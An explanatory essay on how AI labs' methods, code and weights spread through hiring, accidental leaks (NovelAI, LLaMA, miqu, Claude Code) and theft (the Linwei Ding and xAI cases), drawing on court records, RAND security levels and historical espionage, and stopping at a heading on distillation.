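Eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), OpenAI's law firm. xAI claimed that OpenAI had organised the departures to obtain its secrets, including the source code of its Grok models.

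xAI's most serious allegations concerned two engineers. It alleged that one of them, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire code base to a personal cloud account, and that the other had copied source code and a recording of a company meeting to his own device. Both had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal around the time they took the files.

The allegations about the others were weaker. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), xAI alleged that two had kept work chats on their personal devices, and that one had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not accuse two of the others of taking anything.

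OpenAI replied that its recruiting was routine. It said that a link xAI had described as a way to send stolen code led to a packet about employee benefits. It also said that the second engineer had deleted the material before he joined and that Li had never worked at OpenAI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would mean the defendant broke the law. Lin found that xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI but not what OpenAI had done. In her view, the timing of the downloads and the shared recruiter did not make it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged theft. She reasoned that if those facts were enough, a company could be liable whenever a new hire had taken files from a previous job.

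According to Beck Reed Riden, an earlier version of the complaint claimed that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own training systems. But Lin found no alleged facts indicating that the former employees had used any stolen secrets at OpenAI.

xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused in March, on the grounds that it should have looked into the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

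xAI's complaint, filed later that month, centred on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a subject Li understood well, and wanted to learn how xAI had made Grok 4, released in July 2025. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026 and did not allow xAI to file another. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. She wrote that asking about past projects and working out where a candidate would fit are routine parts of hiring. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her as saying that a different ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

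If other courts follow this reasoning, job interviews are a fairly safe way for ideas to spread. A laboratory that interviews twenty people from a competitor and hires two has heard all twenty describe their work. Candidates still risk a lawsuit if they reveal secrets, and a careful company will tell them not to. But a general answer about which problems took longest to solve could be useful without being a trade secret.

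The ruling may be overturned. xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit by 13 July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### The case against Xuechen Li

Neither dismissal settled whether anyone took files from xAI. Lin wrote in February that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant in that case.

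xAI had already sued Li separately on 28 August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of trade secret misappropriation, fraud, breaking his confidentiality agreement and violating California's law on computer data. It says he sold about $7 million of company stock and resigned three days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI also says that, with a criminal lawyer present, Li admitted in writing that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks. Li has denied wrongdoing.

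On 2 September Lin issued a temporary order that barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that all its material in his possession was deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. This protected xAI's code but weakened its case against OpenAI, because Li never started the job where he might have used the code.

Li also faces a federal criminal investigation. His court filings say that FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him, and took phones, computers and notebooks. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison for each count, and prosecutors have already charged another AI worker with it, the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. Li has therefore invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Judge Lin ruled that Li must attend questioning but may refuse individual questions.

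The civil case was still active in June 2026. If xAI wins, or prosecutors charge and convict Li, that could establish that he took the code, but it would not show that OpenAI or any other laboratory had learned from it.

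## Leaked code, weights and documents

If Xuechen Li did take xAI's code, it could have helped only the people he showed it to. A leak on the open internet gives the same material to every competitor at once, so no single rival gains much over the others, although all of them may gain on the owner. The owner also finds out quickly and can bring forward a launch or ask websites to remove copies, whereas it may not know about a quiet theft.

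A theft can also turn into a leak. In May 2026 attackers broke into a code system at the French AI company Mistral. A group then advertised about 450 of the company's repositories for $25,000 and threatened to publish them for free if nobody bought them within a week, according to TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026). The thieves could not have sold the code once they had published it, whereas a single buyer might have kept it private.

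### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI, an American company that sells online tools for writing stories and making pictures, launched an image generator on 3 October 2022, Nieman Lab reported. The company had built it by further training Stable Diffusion, a public image model, on anime-style drawings. Within days, the code and weights were circulating as a free download. NovelAI said an intruder had got into its code repositories, so this leak began as a theft.

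Hobbyists were the main users. The developer of a popular free program for running Stable Diffusion soon made it compatible with the leaked model. Critics accused him of copying NovelAI's code, which he denied. Other people merged the leaked weights with those of other models by averaging them:

w = (1 − λ)w₁ + λw₂

Here w₁ is a weight in one model, w₂ is the matching weight in the other, and λ is the share taken from the second. Merging works only if the two models have the same structure, as different versions of Stable Diffusion do. It needs no training and very little compute. If someone makes a merge with a 30% share from the leaked model, and somebody else mixes that equally with a third model, the leaked model's share of the result is 15%. Many users believed that Anything V3, a popular image model that appeared that November, was a mixture of this kind.

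NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, tried to stop the copying by sending a takedown notice to the code-sharing site GitHub, which made it public. Anlatan complained that one user had distributed its model and development code for the second time. But removing the original files does not remove the leaked model from mixtures that contain it, and the makers of those mixtures may not know it is there.

The methods would have become public almost immediately even without the leak, because NovelAI described its main changes to Stable Diffusion in a blog post that same month. An open project called Waifu Diffusion had already trained Stable Diffusion on similar drawings. The leak mainly added the finished weights, which NovelAI was charging people to use.

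### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* lists the four sizes as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's paper explained the design and named the public sources of the training data. It also reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was more than 13 times larger.

Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March someone posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice reported that Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers.

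By the next day, one user had the smallest model running in about 22 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023). A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on ordinary laptops. It used quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Using four bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks the smallest model's weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, and the largest model's from 130 to about 33.

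Other projects followed quickly, though not all of them needed the weights.

| Project | Date in 2023 | What its makers did | Needed LLaMA's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 10 March | Ran LLaMA on laptops | Yes; users supplied their own copy |
| Alpaca | 13 March | Stanford researchers trained the smallest model to follow instructions, for under $600 | Yes |
| Vicuna | 30 March | University researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter model on conversations with ChatGPT | Yes |
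| RedPajama | 17 April | The start-up Together and its partners rebuilt the training data from Meta's description | No |
| MPT-7B | 5 May | The start-up MosaicML trained its own model and reported similar quality to the smallest LLaMA | No |
| OpenLLaMA | May and June | Berkeley researchers trained a new model with LLaMA's design on the RedPajama data | No |

On 18 July, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2. Anyone could download it and most companies could use it commercially, although the licence excluded those with more than 700 million monthly users.

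### Did the LLaMA leak start open model development?

The best-known version of this claim comes from a Google engineer's memo, which itself leaked in May 2023. He argued that once people outside the big companies had LLaMA's weights, they needed only weeks to solve problems that Google was still working on. He concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage.

Open language models existed before LLaMA. The volunteer research group EleutherAI released one with 20 billion parameters in February 2022, and an international project released BLOOM, with 176 billion, that July. Meta also published the weights of most of its OPT models in 2022. Many people wanted LLaMA because it was much better for its size than any of these.

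Meta's approval scheme also weakens the claim. University researchers, the kind of people Meta was approving, made Alpaca and Vicuna, and they could probably have done the same work without the leak. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA models. The leak mattered most to people Meta would probably have turned down or kept waiting, such as hobbyists without a university post. Without it, llama.cpp would have had far fewer users in its first months.

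Without the leak, those people would have waited about two more months for a good small model, until MPT-7B appeared, and at most four and a half months for one as large as the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, until Llama 2. These estimates assume that the leak did not affect either release. It may have encouraged Meta to release Llama 2 openly by showing how much outsiders would build, in which case its effect was larger. Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in June 2023 to complain about the leak, but Meta still released Llama 2 six weeks later.

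The evidence suggests only that the LLaMA leak widened and sped up a movement that already existed. It gave competing laboratories few new ideas, because Meta had published the design a week earlier. For example, DeepSeek's first general language model largely followed LLaMA's design, which the company's engineers could read in Meta's paper.

### GPT-4's design, July 2023

The details that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 soon reached the press. In March 2023, the month of the launch, the news site Semafor reported that the model had one trillion parameters. In June the programmer George Hotz claimed that it consisted of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each. On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) published a longer account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for subscribers to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI. Its details soon leaked onto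 Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin.

That account described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). It said the model had 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each and used two at a time. The experts would total 1,776 billion parameters, close to the 1,760 billion that Hotz's figures imply, though he described only eight experts. The agreement is weak confirmation, because both accounts may come from the same people. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has not confirmed the design.

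If the account was right, rivals learned that OpenAI had used a mixture of experts for GPT-4, its most important model. They could be more confident in spending money on one of their own, but they still needed the data, the training settings and the chips. Patel and Wong thought other companies could replicate the design, and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon.

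Rivals could have considered this approach without the leak, since Google had published papers on it in 2021. Two months before GPT-4 came out, *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) discussed which techniques OpenAI would use to get past the limits of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In December 2023, Mistral released Mixtral, an open-weight model that has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. Its report compares the design with Google's *GShard*. The leak may have helped persuade Mistral that the approach was worth the money, but Mistral could have got the design from public papers alone.

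### The "miqu" model, January 2024

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and links to it spread through 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had made the model by training Meta's Llama 2 further, and finished the main training in September 2023.

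The leaked copy was quantised, which reduced its precision. It also had a watermark, which may have helped Mistral work out whose copy it was. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most cases in early tests by users. In one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. Informal tests from the first few days are weak evidence of overall quality, but they explain why people were interested.

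Hobbyists converted the weights back to a format suitable for further training and merged them with other models. On the Hugging Face discussion page *Ethical issue(s)*, users debated whether the model should stay online, and one said that Mistral seemed not to care.

Mistral had good reason to be relaxed, because the leaked model was already four months old. Alibaba released Qwen1.5-72B, an open-weight model of similar size, within about a week of the leak, and Meta released the stronger Llama 3 in April, so users got a good free model of this size at most a few months early. Rivals learned that Mistral had quickly built a competitive product on top of Llama 2, but not which data or settings it had used.

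### Claude Code, March 2026

Claude Code is a program that lets Anthropic's Claude models edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. The program determines what information the model receives, which tools it may use and when to ask the user for permission. The model runs on remote servers. Some developers use Claude Code with cheaper models from other companies, including OpenAI, according to The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models*.

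Software companies often compress their code before distributing it, which makes it nearly unreadable. A source map is a file that lets engineers recover the readable version. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included one in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, exposing nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". According to Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, it was the second such exposure in about a year.

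The leaked code showed how Anthropic's engineers get a model to work through long tasks. *Anthropic Goes Open Source* (aicentral, 2026) describes a coordinator that divides a job between several assistants, and a memory system that keeps long sessions from getting muddled. The code also contained about 20 features that Anthropic had built but not released. Futurism's *Rules For Thee* notes that the leak did not expose the model's weights, and a program of this kind doesn't contain the recipe for training the model.

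People copied the code on GitHub more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article in an AI newsletter. Anthropic asked GitHub to take down more than 8,000 copies. Chinese developers published detailed analyses of the design, even though Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to use Claude.

The clearest case of reuse is Claw Code, by the student Sigrid Jin. He used an AI tool to rebuild the program's core in another programming language, Python, within hours. Other users had copied his project almost 100,000 times by early April, according to Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*. Copying a project takes one click, so most of those copies probably reflect curiosity.

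Press accounts of the leak name no competing company that adopted the code. A company that borrowed from it would have no reason to say so, and its engineers could use a general idea without copying a line. But competitors that wanted to study a working program of this kind had better options, since OpenAI had published the code of its own version, Codex CLI, in April 2025, and Google had published Gemini CLI that June. Much of what competitors could learn from the leak had therefore been available for about a year, although Shrivastava relays the view that it gave every competitor "a free engineering education". The unreleased features were the newest information, and rivals would have seen many of them once Anthropic launched them.

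Anthropic had another leak a few days earlier, when a default setting in its publishing system made nearly 3,000 internal documents public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). They included draft announcements of a model called Claude Mythos, described as larger than Anthropic's Opus models, very expensive to run and especially good at cybersecurity. These details were useful to competitors planning their own launches, but didn't explain how to build such a model. Within a month, Anthropic had given about 40 companies access to the model.

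Some people outside those companies then got access to Mythos. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) that this was almost inevitable, because thousands of people at the approved companies could probably use the model. Such access lets outsiders test a model but doesn't give them the weights.

### What companies may do with leaked material

A company that finds a rival's code online may not be free to use it. Under US federal trade secret law, someone who uses a secret without permission can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that they had learned it through an accident or mistake. An engineer who had read news reports about the Claude Code leak would have had trouble claiming not to know that the code was released by mistake.

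Wide copying can end trade secret protection. In 2004 a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against a man who had republished a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court found that so many people had already spread the program that the information had probably lost its protection. Code that people copy tens of thousands of times in a day may lose protection in the same way.

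*Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the programmer's blog wshoffner.dev, suggests that two exposures within days could also count against Anthropic if a court considered whether it had taken reasonable measures. But the law does not require perfection, so a company would not necessarily lose its protection over a single packaging mistake.

Copyright still applies to leaked code, so copying it can be infringement. Copyright doesn't protect the ideas and methods in the code, and anyone may write a new program that does the same thing. Companies that want to do this safely use a "clean room", in which one team describes what the original program does and another, which has never seen the original, writes the new one. Root.cz's *Anthropic omylem zveřejnil zdrojové kódy Claude Code, probíhá přepis do jiných jazyků* reports that the makers of Claw Code say it copies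 none of Anthropic's code. But Jin began with the leaked program, so he would find it harder than a clean-room team to prove independence.

Copyright may not cover everything that leaks. American law requires a human author, and according to the blog post, no court has decided how much human work is enough when an AI system writes much of a program. It is also unclear whether copyright covers model weights, which come from an automated training process.

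These uncertainties give established companies reason to keep their engineers away from leaked files. If a company is later sued for copying, the other side can cite as evidence that the company's staff had seen the original and that the two programs are similar. Leaked files can also be dangerous to download, and Trend Micro (2026) describes criminals using the Claude Code name to spread malicious software. Hobbyists and companies beyond the practical reach of American courts have less to lose from a lawsuit, so leaked code and weights may help them more than they help the owner's largest competitors. Facts in the press, such as GPT-4's reported size, are much safer to use, because copyright doesn't cover facts and widespread publication usually ends their secrecy.

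## Theft and espionage

Theft leaves much less public evidence than a leak does, because a stolen method is worth most to a thief who keeps it secret. Much of what outsiders know about theft comes from court cases. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has an unusually full record.

### What Linwei Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the systems that make thousands of AI chips run as one computer. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023 he uploaded internal documents to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They claimed that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, puts the number of pages in question at 2,425, about a sixth of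 the total.

That figure is still an allegation. Prosecutors grouped the secrets into seven categories and brought one theft charge for each, so the guilty verdicts don't establish that every one of those pages was secret.

All seven categories of secrets concerned Google's computing infrastructure. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026) lists the design of Google's own AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs), its systems for using graphics chips, the software that divides work among the chips, and a custom network card. Someone who had all these secrets would know more about building and running a large computer for AI, but would still need a training method, data and engineers to produce a good model.

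Some of the material would also have been hard to use outside Google. TPU designs are of limited use to a company that buys its chips from Nvidia, as Ding and his first Chinese business partner planned to do in February 2023. One Chinese company that considered hiring Ding told a recruiter that Google had developed most of its own infrastructure and that Google engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. The software and networking designs probably had wider uses, since anyone with thousands of chips has to keep them all in use.

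### What he did with it

In June 2022 Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. That August its chairman asked him to tell the software team about Google's internal document library, and then asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was once somebody had left the job. American law, however, can protect even memorised facts. Ding also still worked at Google, and he already had nearly 600 of its documents in his own account.

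The two men tried to raise between $5 million and $8 million in the spring of 2023. None of the three investment firms they met invested, and one complained that the pitch left out too many technical details. Ding then set up his own company, Zhisuan. In his slides for an investor event in Beijing that November, he promised to copy Google's computing platform, improve it and adapt it to Chinese conditions. MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that ran the event, had agreed to take 7% of the company.

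Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anybody. The closest thing to a transfer was a video he made for his application to MiraclePlus, which an executive there watched. Prosecutors alleged that in the video he explained technology Google had built.

Prosecutors and the defence disagreed about how much the documents could have helped Zhisuan. Prosecutors said the documents would have let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, told the jury it was very implausible that anybody could reproduce even parts of Google's system from the 105 documents. The defence also pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. Both sides may have been partly right, since designs can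 save an experienced team many decisions without being enough to build from.

Ding incorporated Zhisuan in October 2023, and FBI agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing. By then the company had two full-time employees, one part-time employee and a list of customers it hoped to win, but apparently no working computer of the kind it advertised. Mint reported that his lawyers have since described the company as defunct.

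### The verdict, the acquittal and the sentence

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that the charge doesn't require the government to have ordered the theft or taken part in it, according to Courthouse News.

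Chhabria let the theft convictions stand in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts.

The acquittal depended on the timing of the thefts and of Ding's contacts with Chinese state bodies. At trial, prosecutors had treated the uploads that ended in the spring of 2023 as the crime. But most of their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn, when he met a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials in Chongqing and applied to a government talent programme. He downloaded the files to his own computer that December, while he was seeking to work with these bodies, but in Chhabria's view prosecutors had never presented the download to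 the jury as a theft.

Chhabria wrote that the evidence from that autumn "merely suggested" an intent to make money off the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The finding concerns Ding's state of mind when he copied the files. Google's designs could still have reached a state-owned company if one had later become a customer of Zhisuan.

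On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years and the defence for home confinement, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. Ding must also pay just over $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Mint reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026) reports it as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

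The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit, and Chhabria thought it too lenient. American sentencing guidelines raise the range for theft as the financial loss grows, so the low range suggests that the court did not attribute a large loss to the copying, even though Google had spent years developing the technology.

Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors may also appeal the acquittal, but the standard for overturning it is high, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

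### How Google found out

Google had a chance to stop Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. Some contained information about other employees, so the staff suspected that he might be planning to take a new job and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video. Ding, who had already uploaded the 14,000 pages, denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case.

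Google discovered the rest later that month because someone outside the company told it about the presentation in Beijing. If Ding had been more discreet there, Google might not have looked again. Its software tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day. If such a system wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would produce 60 false alarms a day, and investigators would have to find a real theft among them.

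### The OpenAI forum and other cases

In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. This is closer to a theft of algorithmic insights than Ding's case, because employees presumably discussed methods on the forum. The newspaper did not identify any particular method, and there is no public evidence that a rival has used a stolen one.

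OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and that they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Journalists revealed the intrusion 15 months later. Meanwhile, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security.

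An older case at Google shows how little one can learn from the number of files taken. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on its self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 files before he left in January 2016 to start a company, which Uber bought that year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, sued Uber. They settled in 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million, though Uber's chief executive said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached Uber. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one document, which tracked the project's progress. President Trump pardoned him before he had served his sentence.

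The table puts these cases beside three that also involve stolen or allegedly stolen material from AI companies.

| Owner and date | Material | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's car project, 2015 | About 14,000 files, many on hardware | Settlement with Uber; guilty plea over one document |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Code and weights of an image model | The material leaked and hobbyists used it |
| Google, 2022–23 | Chip and data-centre designs | Theft convictions; no known working copy |
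| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of its technology | Unknown |
| xAI, 2025 | Source code, allegedly | Xuechen Li denies wrongdoing |
| Mistral, 2026 | About 450 code repositories, according to the thieves | The thieves offered them for sale |

The NovelAI breach is the only case here in which someone stole a company's model weights, and NovelAI was not a frontier laboratory. The material stolen from it reached more people than in any other case because it became public. There is no good evidence in the other cases that a rival laboratory used stolen material to train a better model, though outsiders would have trouble seeing such evidence even if it existed.

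### How much silence proves

Copying a file leaves the original where it was, so the owner may never notice the theft. An owner that does notice may keep quiet to avoid alarming investors and customers, or to keep the thief from learning what it knows. Governments that receive stolen secrets have even less reason to talk, since doing so could expose their sources. George Koval, for example, spied for the Soviet Union inside the American atomic bomb project in the 1940s. The public first heard of this in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award.

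The known cases are also unrepresentative. Ding, for example, advertised his connection with Google's technology on stage. A thief who joined an established laboratory and quietly used what he had copied would be much less likely to appear in court.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough idea of what can be learned when no theft comes to light. Let p be the probability, before checking the news, that a particular laboratory suffered a serious theft in the past three years. Let d be the probability that such a theft would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, and false reports are rare enough to ignore, then

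P(theft | silence) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 50%. Suppose also that the laboratory has a 50% chance of noticing a theft, and that a noticed theft has a 40% chance of becoming public, while unnoticed thefts stay hidden. Then d is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and silence lowers the probability of theft only from 50% to about 44%. If d were 80%, silence would lower it to about 17%. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real value of d. But silence never raises the probability of theft under this formula, so a claim that there is a lot of hidden theft needs other evidence.

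A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against many thefts than against a few. If each theft has a 20% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that ten all stay hidden is 0.8^10, or about 11%. For 30 thefts it is about 0.1%. However, the chances would not be independent if a single intelligence service that is good at hiding its work committed the thefts, because they might all stay hidden for the same reason.

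### Which thefts experts consider most feasible

Expert judgement is another source of evidence, though a weak one for how often theft happens. In a May 2025 workshop and separate contributions, 20 specialists helped Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND assess 44 ways an outsider might obtain a laboratory's insights. The specialists answered yes or no to whether each one was feasible and whether the laboratory could reduce the risk. The team combined the answers into five-point scores and compared them across five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

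The specialists rated threats that involve people, and weaknesses in how a laboratory manages its staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. These threats include employees who accidentally give something away in conversation or at a conference, which technical security alone does little to prevent. The ratings fit the OpenAI case reasonably well, since informal discussion on a forum can be valuable to an intruder who never reaches the weights. But feasible thefts may still be rare, and the answers of 20 specialists can't establish how many have occurred.

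RAND's team also describes five levels of protection, each meant to withstand one class of attacker. The classes come from an earlier RAND study of how to protect model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical measures | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security | Small |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Current good practice in the industry | Small |
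| 3 | Organised criminals and disloyal insiders | Formal classification of information, separated networks, insider-threat programmes, checks on suppliers | Substantial, but workable for an ordinary company |
| 4 and 5 | Leading state agencies, including their top-priority operations at level 5 | Isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to change how the whole organisation works |

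From the second level up, the main principle is to divide information so that fewer people know all of it. This is harder with insights than with weights. A laboratory can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers need to discuss ideas to improve them. A team that can't see what another team has tried may repeat its failed experiments. A laboratory may also need government help to reach the top two levels, and one that expects to need those levels would have to start planning years ahead.

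RAND's team does not estimate how much tighter security would slow research. If it slowed a laboratory's research by 10%, after a year the laboratory would be about five weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. To preserve the laboratory's lead over a rival, the security would have to delay that rival by more than five weeks. Strict protection is therefore easier to justify for a few insights that would be hard to find independently than for everything a laboratory knows.

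### What East Germany gained from industrial spying

Nobody has measured how much stolen AI secrets help their recipients, but economists have measured the effect of industrial espionage in East Germany. When the communist state collapsed, its foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its files, but a database survived on computer tape, and staff at the secret police archive later managed to read it. The database recorded the information that informants had sent in, with dates and subject keywords.

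Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the entries from 1970 to 1989 in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020). They sorted the information by industry and looked at what happened afterwards to the gap in total factor productivity between West and East Germany. Total factor productivity is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. In simplified form, they estimated

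change in the gap = −β × (information received / industry's output) + other factors

Glitz and Meyersson found that East German industries caught up with West Germany faster when they received more stolen information for their size. They estimate that without the spying, the average productivity gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. A relatively small number of high-quality reports accounted for most of the benefit, and industries that were already close to the West German standard gained the most.

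The spies may have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. The result held up in a wide range of checks, including some that accounted for other kinds of technology transfer, but East German economic statistics are hard to interpret and the researchers could not run an experiment. Western export controls also kept East Germany from buying much of the technology it wanted, so spying probably added more there than it would in a field where competitors publish many of their methods and release some of their models.

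Glitz and Meyersson also found signs that stolen technology displaced East Germany's own research. An engineer copying a Western machine has less time to design a new one, and the Western company may have moved on by the time he finishes. The historian Kristie Macrakis, in *Seduced by Secrets* (2008), describes how the country relied on espionage and smuggling to try to catch up in microelectronics. In 1988 its engineers presented samples of a one-megabit memory chip to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. Japanese companies were already selling such chips in large numbers, and East Germany never managed to mass-produce its own.

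### How much time Soviet spies saved

The Soviet Union began an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb in August 1945 and tested its first one on 29 August 1949. That bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had described to Soviet intelligence. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that spying had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, who could use Soviet sources, put the saving at one to two years in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). By his estimate, the project would have taken five or six years without spying, which shortened it by a fifth to a third.

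Soviet physicists also had their own design, which was lighter and roughly twice as powerful. They tested it in September 1951, two years after they tested their copy of the American bomb. Without the American design, they would presumably have put more effort into their own and finished it sooner, so two years looks like a reasonable upper limit on the time espionage saved them.

The spies could not supply uranium, and Holloway considers its scarcity one of the main limits on the Soviet timetable. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project, suspected that the intelligence might be a deception. His scientists therefore repeated many of the calculations and experiments, which took up some of the time the stolen documents might have saved. A laboratory that steals a training recipe would have a similar reason to test it before committing thousands of chips.

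Security at Los Alamos involved the same trade-off that RAND's team describes. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, wanted each group of scientists to know only what its own work required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, expected the work to go faster if the scientists discussed the whole problem together, and he persuaded Groves to let them. It probably did go faster, but Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, took part in the discussions.

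The Soviet Union also learned a good deal from public information. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a bomb was possible. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project that described several ways of producing the material for a bomb. Soviet officials quickly had it translated for their engineers. The report left out the design that Fuchs had supplied, but it helped the Soviets see which industrial methods had worked.

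## Training a model on a rival's outputs

A company can distil a competitor's model without taking any files. Its developers send prompts to that model, called the teacher, and train their own, the student, to reproduce the answers, usually after throwing out any that are wrong or badly written. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer skills from large models to small ones. Laboratories routinely distil their own models for this purpose, but distilling somebody else's without permission is controversial.

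### Matching probabilities and matching text

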